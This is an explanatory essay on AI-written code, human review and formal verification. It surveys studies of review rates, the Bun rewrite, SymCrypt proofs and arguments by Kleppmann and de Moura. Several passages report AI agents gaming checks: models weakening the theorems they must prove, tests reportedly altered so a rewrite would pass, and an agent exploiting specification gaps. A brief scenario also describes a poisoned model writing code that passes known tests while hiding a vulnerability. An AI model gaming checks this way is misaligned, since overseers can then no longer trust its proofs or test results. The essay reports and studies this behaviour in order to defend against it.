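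Restating formulas in plain language is popular but helps reviewers less than one might expect. Siu and colleagues showed participants some rules as formulas, some as English text and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. An AI model explaining the misplaced-bracket formula might also give its intended meaning rather than its actual one, as the human reader did. For that error, having Lean print the formula with all its brackets would be more useful.

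Diagrams may help people read specifications faster. In *Experimental Comparison of the Comprehensibility of a UML-based Formal Specification*, Razali, Snook and colleagues had 41 students answer questions about a text-only specification and one that combined diagrams with text. The students scored 0.75 points a minute with diagrams and 0.66 without, although they had spent about nine hours learning the text notation and only one hour on the version with diagrams.

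A reviewer can also check a specification by having a verifier prove that it implies an expected consequence. For the largest-number function, adding a smaller number to the list shouldn't change the result. The full specification implies this, but "no element exceeds the result" alone doesn't, because it would allow a result of 9 before the addition and 100 afterwards. For the server, the reviewer could check that a second request also receives a reply, and the proof would fail if the formula lacked "always".

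One such question, which suits almost every specification, is whether each permitted input has at least one acceptable answer. The formula with the misplaced bracket fails this check immediately. Siu and colleagues propose another way to counter the habit of approving whatever is on the page, which is to show reviewers several specifications and ask which one is right. An AI system could easily write the alternatives, each with an example on which it differs from the others, so the reviewer has to choose between concrete results.

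## Whether people now review specifications instead of code

Some programmers expect people to stop reading AI-written code and to review its specification or tests instead, and expect the software to be safer as a result. These changes don't have to happen together. A company could stop reading code without reading anything in its place, and its software might then get worse. There is good evidence that people review a smaller share of the code than they used to. There is much less evidence that they read specifications instead, and almost none that doing so makes software safer.

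### How much code people still read

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of patches they merged. The average active developer went from about 21 patches a month to 44, and by the end of the study the company labeled about 90% of its patches as AI-written.

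The total number of patches roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with, and the company relied increasingly on automated review:

| What a patch received | Share at first | Share by the end |
|---|---|---|
| A review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
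| A person's approval without any comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

People reviewed a smaller share of patches than before, but there were so many more patches that they probably reviewed over twice as many. When He and colleagues compared patches of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments.

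*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports similar results for a much larger sample, of 54,000 to 162,000 merged patches per quarter. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the patches that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for patches that did. Reviewers also wrote only about half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024, whoever had written the code.

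Public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, may be moving the other way. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in mid-2025 over half of the merged patches by AI agents had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written patches. But for 40.1% of the agents' patches, only the developer who ran the agent had examined the code, compared with 21.5% for human-written patches. Agents' patches get less independent review than human ones if that developer counts as the author, but more if the developer counts as a reviewer.

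Surveys suggest that many developers skip checks they consider necessary. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* describes one by Sonar, which sells code review tools and so benefits from concern about unchecked code. In that survey, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only about half reviewed it before committing it (saving it to the project's history). Another person may still read the code before it reaches users. The survey also found that 38% said AI-written code takes more work to review than a colleague's.

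Even when a human review is recorded, the reviewer may have read less of the code than reviewers used to. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers said they used AI to understand patches or guide their review. Some may approve a patch after reading mostly an AI explanation of it.

### What reviewers say they need

If tests were replacing reading, reviewers should be more willing to approve an AI-written patch because its tests pass. They report the opposite. In October 2026, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, published a survey of 239 software practitioners, who answered the same questions about human-written and AI-written patches. One question asked what most often convinces them that they have checked a patch enough to approve it:

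| What is enough | Human-written patches | AI-written patches |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Their own reasoning through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |

The respondents still wanted tests. To check difficult logic, 65.0% ran or inspected tests for AI-written patches, compared with 52.1% for human-written ones. But they were less willing to rely on tests alone when a patch was AI-written, and some complained that AI-written tests are superficial. If they ran out of time to check part of a patch, 43.9% would block an AI-written one until somebody resolved the doubt, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

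These answers are self-reports, and they differ from the records of the company in He and colleagues' study. The two may be compatible, because Rahman and colleagues recruited many of their respondents from open-source projects, where a maintainer can usually leave a doubtful patch waiting. An employee with twice as many patches to review, at a company with a public target for merging them, probably has less freedom to do that.

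Developers also show little sign of expecting to switch to reviewing specifications. In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026) asked 100 developers at five companies what they review now and what they expect to review in five years. Of these developers, 86% said they review the main program code now, and 89% expected to in five years. They also expected to review more tests, configuration files and documentation. While 47% expected to spend more time on review, 23% expected to spend less. The questionnaire didn't list specifications as an option, although respondents could add their own answers.

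### Merging a million lines

Some AI-written patches are too large for anyone to read in full. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate its 535,000 lines from Zig to Rust in 11 days. He was the only engineer supervising. He explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that he wanted to prevent a type of memory error that kept causing crashes. He also discloses that he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.

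The patch added more than a million lines, which would take about a year of full-time work to read at 500 lines an hour. Sumner relied on other evidence. In passages quoted by Willison (2026), he recalls deciding to merge the new version after a large share of the tests had started passing and he had seen how closely the Rust code matched the Zig code. The tests contained about a million assertions and did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so they could check both versions. Sumner also used adversarial review, in which the reviewer looks for reasons to reject the code. For most of the 11 days he read the agents' output, and when he found a problem he had Claude change the process that produced the code.

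According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner spent about three hours discussing the translation with Claude, which turned the discussion into a 600-line guide. The guide gives instructions for writing the Rust code, such as which libraries to avoid. The old program and its tests, not the guide, specified what Bun had to do, so Sumner had far less need to review a new specification than someone building a new program would.

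The results were mixed. Anthropic began using the Rust version inside its coding tool, Claude Code, in June, and Willison quotes Sumner as writing that "barely anyone noticed". But according to *Opinion on Bun's RIIR*, somebody reported one day after the merge that the code failed a check by Miri, a tool that detects Rust code whose behavior the language doesn't define. Such code can pass every test and still misbehave later.

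Critics also complained that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass, and that users were finding faults the Zig version didn't have, according to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*. The first complaint matters, if it is right, because the tests were the main reason to believe that the two versions behaved alike. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* adds that Bun had still not published a stable release of the new version in mid-August, three months after the merge.

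### A bank simulation whose code nobody read

The Bun project relied on tests and an older program instead of a full reading of the code. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026), a researcher at IBM, tried using a specification instead. Farchi described money transfers at an online bank in English with some mathematical notation, and ChatGPT wrote a program that simulated them. Farchi never read the code line by line.

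The central requirement was that a transfer must not change the total amount of money in all the accounts. ChatGPT pointed out ambiguities in the description, including a formula that added account names instead of balances. It then wrote a proof that transfers meet the requirement, and Farchi read the proof. The finished program also compared the total before and after every transfer.

Farchi later added transfers scheduled for a future date. The program grew from 106 lines to 265, but the requirement stayed the same and the proof barely changed, because a scheduled transfer is an ordinary transfer that happens later.

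Farchi acknowledges the experiment's limits. The proof is about the description, and nobody proved that the code follows it. The same person wrote the specification and judged from the program's output whether it worked. Farchi recommends writing a formal version of the specification in Z before the code, but here ChatGPT wrote the Z version afterwards, so that version couldn't have guided the code. The program was also short enough to read in less than an hour.

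Reading the specification did expose a serious mistake. ChatGPT's Z version named the user sending the money but never required the account to belong to that user. A program could meet this specification and still let people take money from someone else's account. The proof didn't reveal the problem because theft doesn't change the total.

The published specification has another gap. The proof assumes that the money moves between two different accounts, but nothing in the specification requires this. If someone transfers 30 from an account containing 100 to the same account, a program might calculate both new balances, 70 for the sender and 130 for the receiver, before saving them in that order. The account would end up with 130, and the bank's total would be 30 too high. The program's check on the total would catch this only if the simulation happened to include such a transfer.

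### Encryption code with a protected specification

Microsoft and several research institutes used a stricter process for SymCrypt, the library that provides encryption for Windows. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, organized the work into what they call verification campaigns:

1. People and AI agents translate the published standard for an encryption method into Lean. They do this independently of the Rust code and keep as close as they can to the wording of the standard.
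2. Agents study the Rust code, its tests, and a Lean version of the code that a conversion tool produces.
3. Agents write a theorem about each function but leave out the proofs. Reviewers then check the theorems for the functions that other programs will call.
4. Agents write the proofs, and Lean checks them.

While working on the proofs, agents cannot edit the specifications, assumptions or code without a person's explicit approval. Without this rule, an agent that failed to prove a theorem could replace it with an easier one, and Lean would accept the result. Ho and colleagues report that models still try to weaken what they have to prove, so people need to read the theorem statements carefully.

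Reviewers had a manageable 2,827 lines of core specifications to read, about a sixth of the length of the 16,680 lines of Rust. The agents also wrote about 125,000 lines of proofs that nobody had to read. Reviewers could compare each specification line by line with the official standard. The team also ran the specifications on the official test examples.

One of the bugs they found shows why the specification should not come from the code. A function compared two lists of numbers and should have returned 255 if they were equal and 0 otherwise. The code shifted a number right by 8 bits instead of 16, so it returned the wrong value for some unequal lists, which could have exposed information about a secret. The mistake is hard to see in the code, but the theorem states the intended result in one line, and the faulty function couldn't satisfy it. If an agent had written the theorem by describing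 what the code did, the proof might have succeeded despite the bug.

Engineers still write and maintain SymCrypt's production code, so the project is better evidence that people review specifications alongside code than in place of it. Encryption is also an unusually favorable case because it has published standards that experts have already agreed on. Few other programs have such an exact description written before the code.

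### Specification documents in everyday programming

Ordinary programmers are more likely to encounter specifications through tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit, which organize AI programming around written requirements that a person can review before an agent writes the code. The requirements are in everyday language, so, as Lahiri points out, no machine can check the code against them. Someone who approves the requirements still has to read the code, test it, or trust that the agent followed them.

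The documents can also be long. Birgitta Böckeler, a software developer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tried three specification-driven tools in 2025. One turned a small bug fix into four descriptions of what users needed, with 16 conditions for accepting the work. Another, Spec Kit, produced so many repetitive files that she said she would rather review the code. This was one person's experience with early versions of the tools, but it shows that AI-written specifications can create as much reading as they save.

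### When one model writes everything

Reviewing a specification helps most when the specification can conflict with the code. Suppose an AI system misunderstands 5% of requests. If it writes the code, tests and specification from the same misunderstanding, all three will be consistent. The tests will pass, the verifier will accept the proof, and every one of those misunderstandings will go undetected unless a person notices it.

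Now suppose somebody else writes the specification and also misunderstands 5% of requests, but independently. Both will misunderstand only 0.25% of requests, and even then the code will pass verification only if the two mistakes are compatible. When only one of them is wrong, the proof will usually fail, and someone will have to find out which version is right. These numbers are invented, and real misunderstandings are rarely independent, because an ambiguous request can mislead everyone who reads it. But even partial independence gives the verifier a chance to expose the mistake.

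In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) similarly argues that an AI reviewer with only the code can judge whether it makes sense, but can't compare it with what the user wanted. Zietsman tested this in three small experiments, each with five Python functions that contained one deliberate bug. AI models reviewed each function five times without a specification. Zietsman also ran scenarios, which are examples of required behavior that a computer can check.

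In the first experiment, the bugs were familiar programming mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years, and Claude found them every time. In the second, the bugs were in rules from particular professions, such as how bond traders estimate an interest rate that falls between two known ones. Claude found three of those bugs in all five attempts and another in four of the five, but it never found the bond-trading bug.

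The third experiment used four AI reviewers and more obscure rules. The reviewers found the bug in 57 of 100 reviews. One function had swapped the fuel reserves for two kinds of aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes and piston-engine planes 30 instead of the reverse. Claude stated in all five of its reviews that the swapped figures were the official rule. A model that makes this mistake could write the wrong numbers into the code, the tests and the specification, and every check would pass. Google's Gemini caught the swap each time, so using a different model to write the specification can help. But all four reviewers missed a rule about medical diagnosis codes in every review, and somebody has to check a rule like that against the official guidelines.

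The scenarios caught every bug in all three experiments, but whoever wrote them knew where the bugs were and aimed a scenario at each one. Someone writing a specification for a real program doesn't have that advantage and could easily leave out the rule that matters, so the results are weak evidence of how well specifications work in practice. Zietsman acknowledges this and describes the results as indicative rather than statistically significant. They are better evidence that AI reviewers miss unfamiliar rules than that a specification would contain those rules.

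An AI-written specification can still be useful when somebody else wrote the code. Lahiri describes a test on hundreds of real bugs in Java projects. AI models wrote postconditions from descriptions in ordinary language, and these caught about one bug in eight. People had written the faulty code, so the models had no particular reason to repeat its mistakes.

### Asking the user

Lahiri argues that the central task in making AI-written code reliable is intent formalization, Lahiri's term for turning what users want into statements that a machine can check. Better proof tools can't do this alone, because only the user can judge whether a specification is right. Lahiri therefore wants tools to ask users a few well-chosen questions instead of giving them a long specification to approve.

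A system called TiCoder has an AI model write several versions of a program, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user about those inputs. Suppose the user wants a program that finds the elements two lists share. Given [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], some versions may return 2 once and others twice. TiCoder shows the user a test that expects 2 twice. If the user says the test is wrong, the system discards the versions that pass it.

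In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. This is a large improvement, but the study was small and used short benchmark problems. The method also relies on the versions making independent mistakes. TiCoder asks about inputs on which the versions disagree, so if every version contained the swapped fuel reserves, that mistake wouldn't prompt a question. Using different models to write the versions would make such a shared mistake less likely, but couldn't rule it out.

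### What is known about safety

The nearest thing to evidence about safety comes from the company that He and colleagues studied. As the share of patches reviewed by a human fell, the share that undid earlier patches also fell slightly. Such a revert happens only if somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the whole patch, so the drop is weak evidence that human reading matters less than people think. He and colleagues warn that reverts miss many defects and don't measure outages or how hard the code will be to maintain.

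Less reassuringly, the researchers also estimate that bug-fix patches per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for patches of all kinds. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. In the two weeks after an AI-written patch merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same project, which is mildly encouraging. But the company had replaced much of its human review with AI review rather than with reviewed specifications, so even a clear improvement in safety would not have shown that specifications were responsible.

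Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of reviewing specifications and reviewing code. A good experiment would randomly assign similar features to teams that review the code or to teams that review a formal specification and let a verifier check the code. Both groups would get the same reviewing time, and the researchers would count the faults that reached users over the following year, including those caused by forgotten requirements. They would also need a group that used the verifier but let an AI system write the specification without human review. Otherwise, if the teams that reviewed specifications did better, the verifier alone might explain it.

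## Whether the benefit belongs to AI-written code or to any checked code

Many people who expect to trust AI-written code more than human code assume that it will come with a proof. Two computer scientists have made well-known cases for this view: Martin Kleppmann, in December 2025, and Leo de Moura, the creator of Lean, who published *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* in February 2026. In its strongest form, their combined argument runs like this:

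1. People can write a formal specification of what matters about a program.
2. People can judge whether the specification is right.
3. A verifier can check the code against the specification without relying on whoever wrote the code.
4. AI makes proofs cheap enough for customers to demand them.
5. Therefore, AI-written code with a proof will be easier to trust than human code as people usually deliver it, with reviews and tests but no proof.

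None of the first four steps requires the code itself to come from an AI system.

### Cheaper proofs for everyone's code

Kleppmann argues that formal verification is rare because it is expensive. Verifying seL4 took about half a person-day per line of code, and he guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can do such work. For most software, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of proofs that would prevent them. Developers have even less reason to pay for proofs because users bear much of the cost of bugs. This calculation changes if AI systems write the proofs.

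The prediction that proofs would take less effort has held up well so far. AI agents took four weeks to verify part of Signal's encryption library, and Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. But the agents in both projects proved properties of existing software. Easier proofs are therefore just as useful to someone who maintains old, handwritten code as to someone who has an AI system write a new program.

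De Moura also argues that an attacker who tampered with an AI model's training data could make it write code with vulnerabilities designed to pass a known test suite. A specification is a standard that doesn't depend on the model. In his example, an AI system rewrites a library that encrypts internet connections. The library has to take the same time whatever the secret key is, or an attacker could learn about the key by timing it. The new version returns the right result on every test but contains a step that depends on the key. An attempt to prove that its timing doesn't depend on the key would fail.

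The proof helps here only if the specification and the model of the machine both include timing. If they do, it would expose the same flaw in code from a careless or dishonest human programmer. A verifier receives code, a specification and a proof, and its verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the code. This supports the third step of the argument, but it also means that the guarantee isn't special to AI-written code. De Moura himself, when he compares Lean with C, says the real comparison is between verified and unverified code.

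### Finding 21 known bugs in existing projects

Human-written code can also benefit from AI checks that stop short of a machine-checked proof. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs that break one of a program's own rules, often without causing a crash. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* reports that the researchers collected 21 bugs for the experiment, all disclosed between 2016 and 2026: nine in SQLite, eight in an image library and four in two compression libraries.

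For each bug, the researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before the fix. The model had to find an input on which the faulty and corrected versions behaved differently. It had three attempts per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each attempt. In some trials, they also told it which rule the bug broke.

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
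| Code review by the AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs | 8 | 21 |
| AI-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |

An informal proof is an argument, not checked by a verifier, that the code is correct. A step the model can't complete may reveal a bug. Symbolic execution analyzes many runs of a program together by using symbols in place of specific inputs. With the rules, the model noticed 13 bugs while reading the code for symbolic execution, but the tool confirmed only two.

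Knowing the rule made a very large difference. In the old version of the largest-number function, for example, a reviewer who knows that the result must be in the list has a good reason to question the starting value of 0. Without that rule, the reviewer must also work out what the function is for. The researchers say the remaining difficulty is forming a hypothesis from the source code alone. A good specification would supply much of the missing information, even without a formal proof.

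The results with the rule are probably better than a real specification would produce. The researchers supplied exactly the rule that each bug broke, which also hinted at where to look. A real specification might contain hundreds of rules, and its author may have left out the one that the bug broke.

Newer models find more of the bugs without the hint than older ones do. In code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory of published bugs may explain part of this improvement. When the researchers described the task without showing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed later. Mythos 5.2 found ten of the 12 bugs that at least one model recognized, and five of the nine that no model recognized.

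The experiment also found 316 bugs beyond the original 21, according to an AI model that checked the findings. Developers had already fixed or knew about 189 of them, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127. The bugs were in widely used projects that people have maintained for years, so handwritten code has plenty to gain from better checks. The experiment didn't include a matching set of AI-written programs, so the results can't show which kind of code gains more.

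### Software with no formula for being right

The first step of the argument assumes that people can specify what matters. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, objects that they can do this for only some software. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. An engine has a precise job, and engineers can state how well it must perform. A seat has to suit the people who sit in it, and although designers can follow guidelines and listen to customers, no formula defines a good one.

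Keles accepts that people can prove some properties of a user interface, and he is optimistic about verification in general. But he wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the properties they have proved. A booking website whose buttons never overlap might still confuse everyone who tries to buy a ticket.

Even where a formula exists, people may disagree about which one to use. De Moura points out that the specification of a medical device or a voting system expresses values as well as logic. In a voting system, for example, somebody has to decide whether to count a ballot with an unclear mark. A formal specification makes that decision easier to find and challenge than if it appeared only in the code, but a verifier can't determine whether the decision was fair.

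When nobody can specify what matters about a program, neither AI-written nor human-written code comes with a useful proof, so proofs give no reason to prefer the AI system's work. A company choosing between an AI-written and a human-written version of a website, for example, would have to try both and consider how well each author usually does.

### Bug reports, proofs and reputation

Keles also disputes that people can easily judge a claim of verification. A bug report concerns one case, so anyone can check it by running the code. The old largest-number function, for example, returns 0 when given −5 and −2. Someone who doubts a proof has to examine the whole trusted base, because the proof covers every permitted input. Keles says he is fairly confident when someone reports a bug, but not when someone announces a verified system.

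This is a good reason to keep testing, but bug reports can't replace a proof, because no number of them can show that a program has no bugs left. Keles had made that point himself in December 2025, when he noted that researchers still find faults in SQLite despite its millions of tests.

Bug reports are also harder to judge in large numbers. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes a search of 281 open-source projects that produced 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. By late May 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 and found 1,726 (90.8%) to be real. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119. Those may well be less reliable, since the 1,900 were probably not chosen at random.

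Confirming that a bug is real also doesn't establish how serious it is. Of 27 vulnerabilities from this search that had received an official identifier, the model had rated 13 more serious than the later reviewers did, and one less serious. It rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that manages long-running tasks, as critical. The maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to use it. They knew how people run the software, which was hard for the model to determine from the source code.

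Keles also argues that when researchers announced that CompCert or seL4 was verified, people assumed they had proved something worth proving, because the work took years and a trivial theorem would have damaged the researchers' standing. Other experts reviewed both projects, built on them, and found bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software by ten and the amount of "formally verified software" by a thousand. Experts can't give all of it the attention they gave CompCert.

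Until recently, the word "verified" was evidence that a machine had accepted a proof and that a skilled person had cared what it proved. An AI system can now produce an accepted proof with little effort, even if nobody has considered whether it proves anything useful. Human authorship therefore has some value even among proved programs, because a careful expert is less likely to choose a vacuous specification. But an expert can also write the specification and leave the code and proof to AI agents. The expert's reputation is then a reason to trust the specification, which the verifier can't check, and it matters much less who wrote the code and proof.

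### Trust as a social process

The idea that proofs need a community behind them is much older than AI-written code. In 1979 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that formal verification would never do for software what proofs do for mathematics. Their main argument went roughly like this:

1. A written proof alone doesn't convince mathematicians that a theorem is true.
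2. They come to believe it through a social process, in which people read the proof, explain it to one another, connect it with what they already know and use it in their own work. Mistakes tend to come out along the way.
3. Proofs about programs are long and dull, so nobody will read them, teach them or use them in this way.
4. Therefore, such proofs can't give people much more confidence in programs.

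The paper describes a hypothetical programmer who gives a verifier a 300-line program and returns a few hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer knows that the program is formally correct, but not whether it is reliable or what happens when someone uses it outside its limits. People who believe that a system can't fail also tend to remove its safeguards, which makes any failure more damaging. The paper calls this the Titanic effect.

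De Millo and colleagues were wrong to think that this scene would never take place because no real program would be perfect enough to pass. The proofs for Anthropic's 123 libraries are far longer than 20,000 lines, and Rocq accepted them. Their worry about what the programmer would then know has held up much better, because a program can satisfy its specification and still fail in ways that nobody thought to rule out.

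One common reply is that the social process can concentrate on the proof checker. People don't have to read every proof if they have read the small program that checks them all. De Moura recommends a checker of a few thousand lines, with independent versions in other languages. He also wants it separate from the company that supplies the AI, which would otherwise have a conflict of interest. Thousands of people can examine and use the same checker, and every proof it accepts benefits from their scrutiny.

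Mathematicians have also begun to accept proofs that nobody can read. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis only as computer code, and Hindustan Times calls the result of Lean's check as close to a confirmation as anyone will be able to offer. This is strong evidence that confidence in a proof doesn't require people to read it.

The case is less reassuring for software. Mathematicians had known the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, had restated it in many ways, and had worked out its consequences, so they understood very well what the proof was supposed to establish. They had put the theorem's statement, rather than its proof, through the social process. The specification of a company's new billing program has no such history, and perhaps two people have read it.

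Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, returned to the paper forty years later and asked, "Who proves that the specification is correct?" He still held that a good proof must explain why something is true. Mathematicians have published over two hundred proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers, which would be pointless if a proof were only a way to check that a theorem is true. When Maryna Viazovska proved which arrangement of spheres is densest in eight dimensions, other mathematicians understood her proof within days. Within a week, she and four of them had used its ideas to settle the same question in 24 dimensions.

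Proofs about programs rarely have this kind of value. Recto describes them, then and now, as long, tedious and full of shallow reasoning. But people who rely on a program usually want to know whether it works, and they can learn that without enjoying the proof. The lack of an explanation matters more to anyone who has to change the program later. An AI agent may be able to write a new proof for the changed program, but somebody still has to understand the old requirements well enough to decide which should change.

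Kleppmann expects people to stop looking at AI-written code, just as they don't look at the machine code that a compiler produces. This comparison partly supports De Millo and colleagues, because programmers trust ordinary compilers without proofs only after huge numbers of people have used the same few compilers and reported their faults. A program that an AI agent writes for one company may have no other users, so its proof would have to replace both that shared experience and people reading the code.

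### What a human author adds

When nobody writes or reads the code, people may miss having somebody to hold responsible. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes a team at StrongDM, a security software company. In February 2026 the team announced a "software factory" in which AI agents write, test and release the code. The engineers design the specifications and test scenarios and watch the results, but do not write or review code.

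Customers can still hold a company like this responsible. Voss, who writes about software on a personal website, describes two laws, neither of which depends on whether a person typed the code. A 2025 California law bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defense that the system acted autonomously. In the European Union, a revised directive that applies from December 2026 treats software as a product, so a company can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't at fault.

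Liability gives companies a reason to find out whether a program is correct, though it doesn't show that the program is. Kleppmann said proofs were rare partly because users, not developers, bear the losses from bugs. If developers have to cover more of those losses, proofs become a better investment, whether a person or an AI system wrote the code.

A human author may also remember what the code was for. For instance, researchers couldn't tell from the Matplotlib issue whether a loaded figure needs its link to its canvas, but the developer who wrote the code for saving figures might have known. An AI agent that starts a new session has only what earlier sessions left behind, such as the code, its history and any notes. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, lists the gap in people's understanding of AI-written programs among the reasons for the new interest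 in verification.

Human memory is an unreliable safeguard, though, because programmers forget things and change jobs. A specification can preserve what the code has to do after its author has left, but it usually doesn't record why, which a maintainer often needs to know before changing the code. If a rule limits transfers to $10,000, for example, the specification won't show whether the limit comes from a law or a rough guess. A team can write the reason beside the rule, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

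Reviewers can question an AI agent about its code as they would a human author, but the agent's explanation may be a plausible reconstruction of its reasons. People also invent reasons for their old decisions. In one of Zietsman's experiments, Claude repeatedly defended the swapped fuel reserves as the official rule, and someone who asked it about the code would probably have received the same wrong answer. A reviewer can ask the agent to state a claim about what the code does as a theorem and prove it, but has to ask the users what they want.

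### How often people's own fixes are wrong

Comparing AI-written code with human code also requires knowing how reliable the human code is. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Zuoning Yin and colleagues studied post-release fixes to four large operating systems (Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial system). They found that at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were wrong and had affected users. Of the fixes for concurrency bugs, which arise when several parts of a program run at the same time, 39% were wrong.

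These figures look similar to the share of AI-written patches that pass SWE-bench Verified and still misbehave, which is probably between a tenth and a quarter. The similarity doesn't show that people and AI systems are equally reliable, because Yin and colleagues counted mistakes in released fixes that had already affected users, while researchers studying AI patches looked for faults in code that had only passed a benchmark's tests. Operating systems are also harder to fix than most Python libraries. The 2011 figures do show that human code, as people usually deliver it, is a fairly low standard to beat.

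In the same study, 27% of the wrong fixes came from developers who had never worked on the affected files. This supports the idea that familiarity with the code helps, but it also shows that human authors don't always have it. A developer new to an operating system's code may know less about a file than an AI agent that has just read the whole project.

More recent comparisons are mixed. In the maintainers' blind review, AI patches that had passed the tests did only about half as well as the human fixes. However, the human fixes came from the projects' own history, so they already met the projects' standards. At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts became slightly rarer as AI came to write most of the patches, which is weak evidence that the AI-written patches were as good as the human-written ones.

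### How much a specification has to cover

Suppose that 10% of human-written changes and 20% of AI-written ones contain a fault, and that the specification rules out 80% of the faults in each group. These numbers are invented. If the authors repair everything that the verifier rejects, the changes compare like this:

| Author | Faulty changes without a proof | Faulty changes with a proof |
|---|---|---|
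| People | 10% | 2% |
| AI | 20% | 4% |

Kleppmann's preference makes sense here, since 4% of AI changes with a proof are faulty, compared with 10% of human changes without one. But human changes with a proof have the lowest fault rate. The proof removes more faults from the AI-written code only because that code had more faults to begin with.

The result also depends on how much the specification covers. If *h* is the share of human changes with a fault, *a* is the share of AI changes with a fault, and *c* is the share of AI faults that the specification rules out, then proved AI code is better than unproved human code when

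*a* × (1 − *c*) < *h*.

With these numbers, *c* has to be above 50%. If the specification ruled out only 40% of the AI system's faults, 12% of its changes would still be faulty after the proof, and the human code without a proof would be safer.

The same specification may also catch a different share of AI faults than of human faults. An agent optimizing a program for speed may exploit whatever the specification leaves out, as Jitskit's agents did when their database stopped storing data. A human engineer would be unlikely to make that mistake, because engineers know without being told that a database must store data. But a specification of simple rules might catch most of a tired programmer's slips.

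### The evidence for each combination

Researchers have some real evidence about each combination of author and check, although they measured different things:

| Author | Review or tests, no proof | Machine-checked proof |
|---|---|---|
| People | At least 14.8% to 24.4% of sampled operating-system fixes were wrong | Testers found no wrong code from CompCert after its developers fixed the unproved front end, and no mistakes in the proved protocols of three distributed systems |
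| AI | Between a tenth and a quarter of patches that pass SWE-bench Verified probably misbehave | Testers found no memory faults in lean-zip's verified code, but 11% to 15% of programs from another pipeline failed hidden tests although their components had passed verification |

The best evidence about what a proof adds comes from human code. When Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers, they found errors in the middle stages of every compiler except CompCert, whose middle stages had been proved correct. People wrote all the compilers, so the result can't be due to a difference between human and AI authors, although CompCert's developers may have been unusually careful.

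The blind review by maintainers comes closest to comparing human and AI code that has passed the same tests, and it favored the human code. For proved code, a fair comparison would need human and AI programs that meet the same specification, with a count of the faults that remain in each. CompCert and its Lean version would be good candidates because they have essentially the same main theorem, but the AI agents translated an existing human design. A difference in faults between the two would therefore be weak evidence of how well agents design a compiler themselves.

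Lean-zip comes closest to testing the popular claim that AI code with a proof deserves more trust than human code without one. People wrote zlib in C without such a proof, and some attacks on it have worked. Files modeled on those attacks caused no memory fault in lean-zip's verified code, but Lean itself protects against such faults, which could explain the whole difference.
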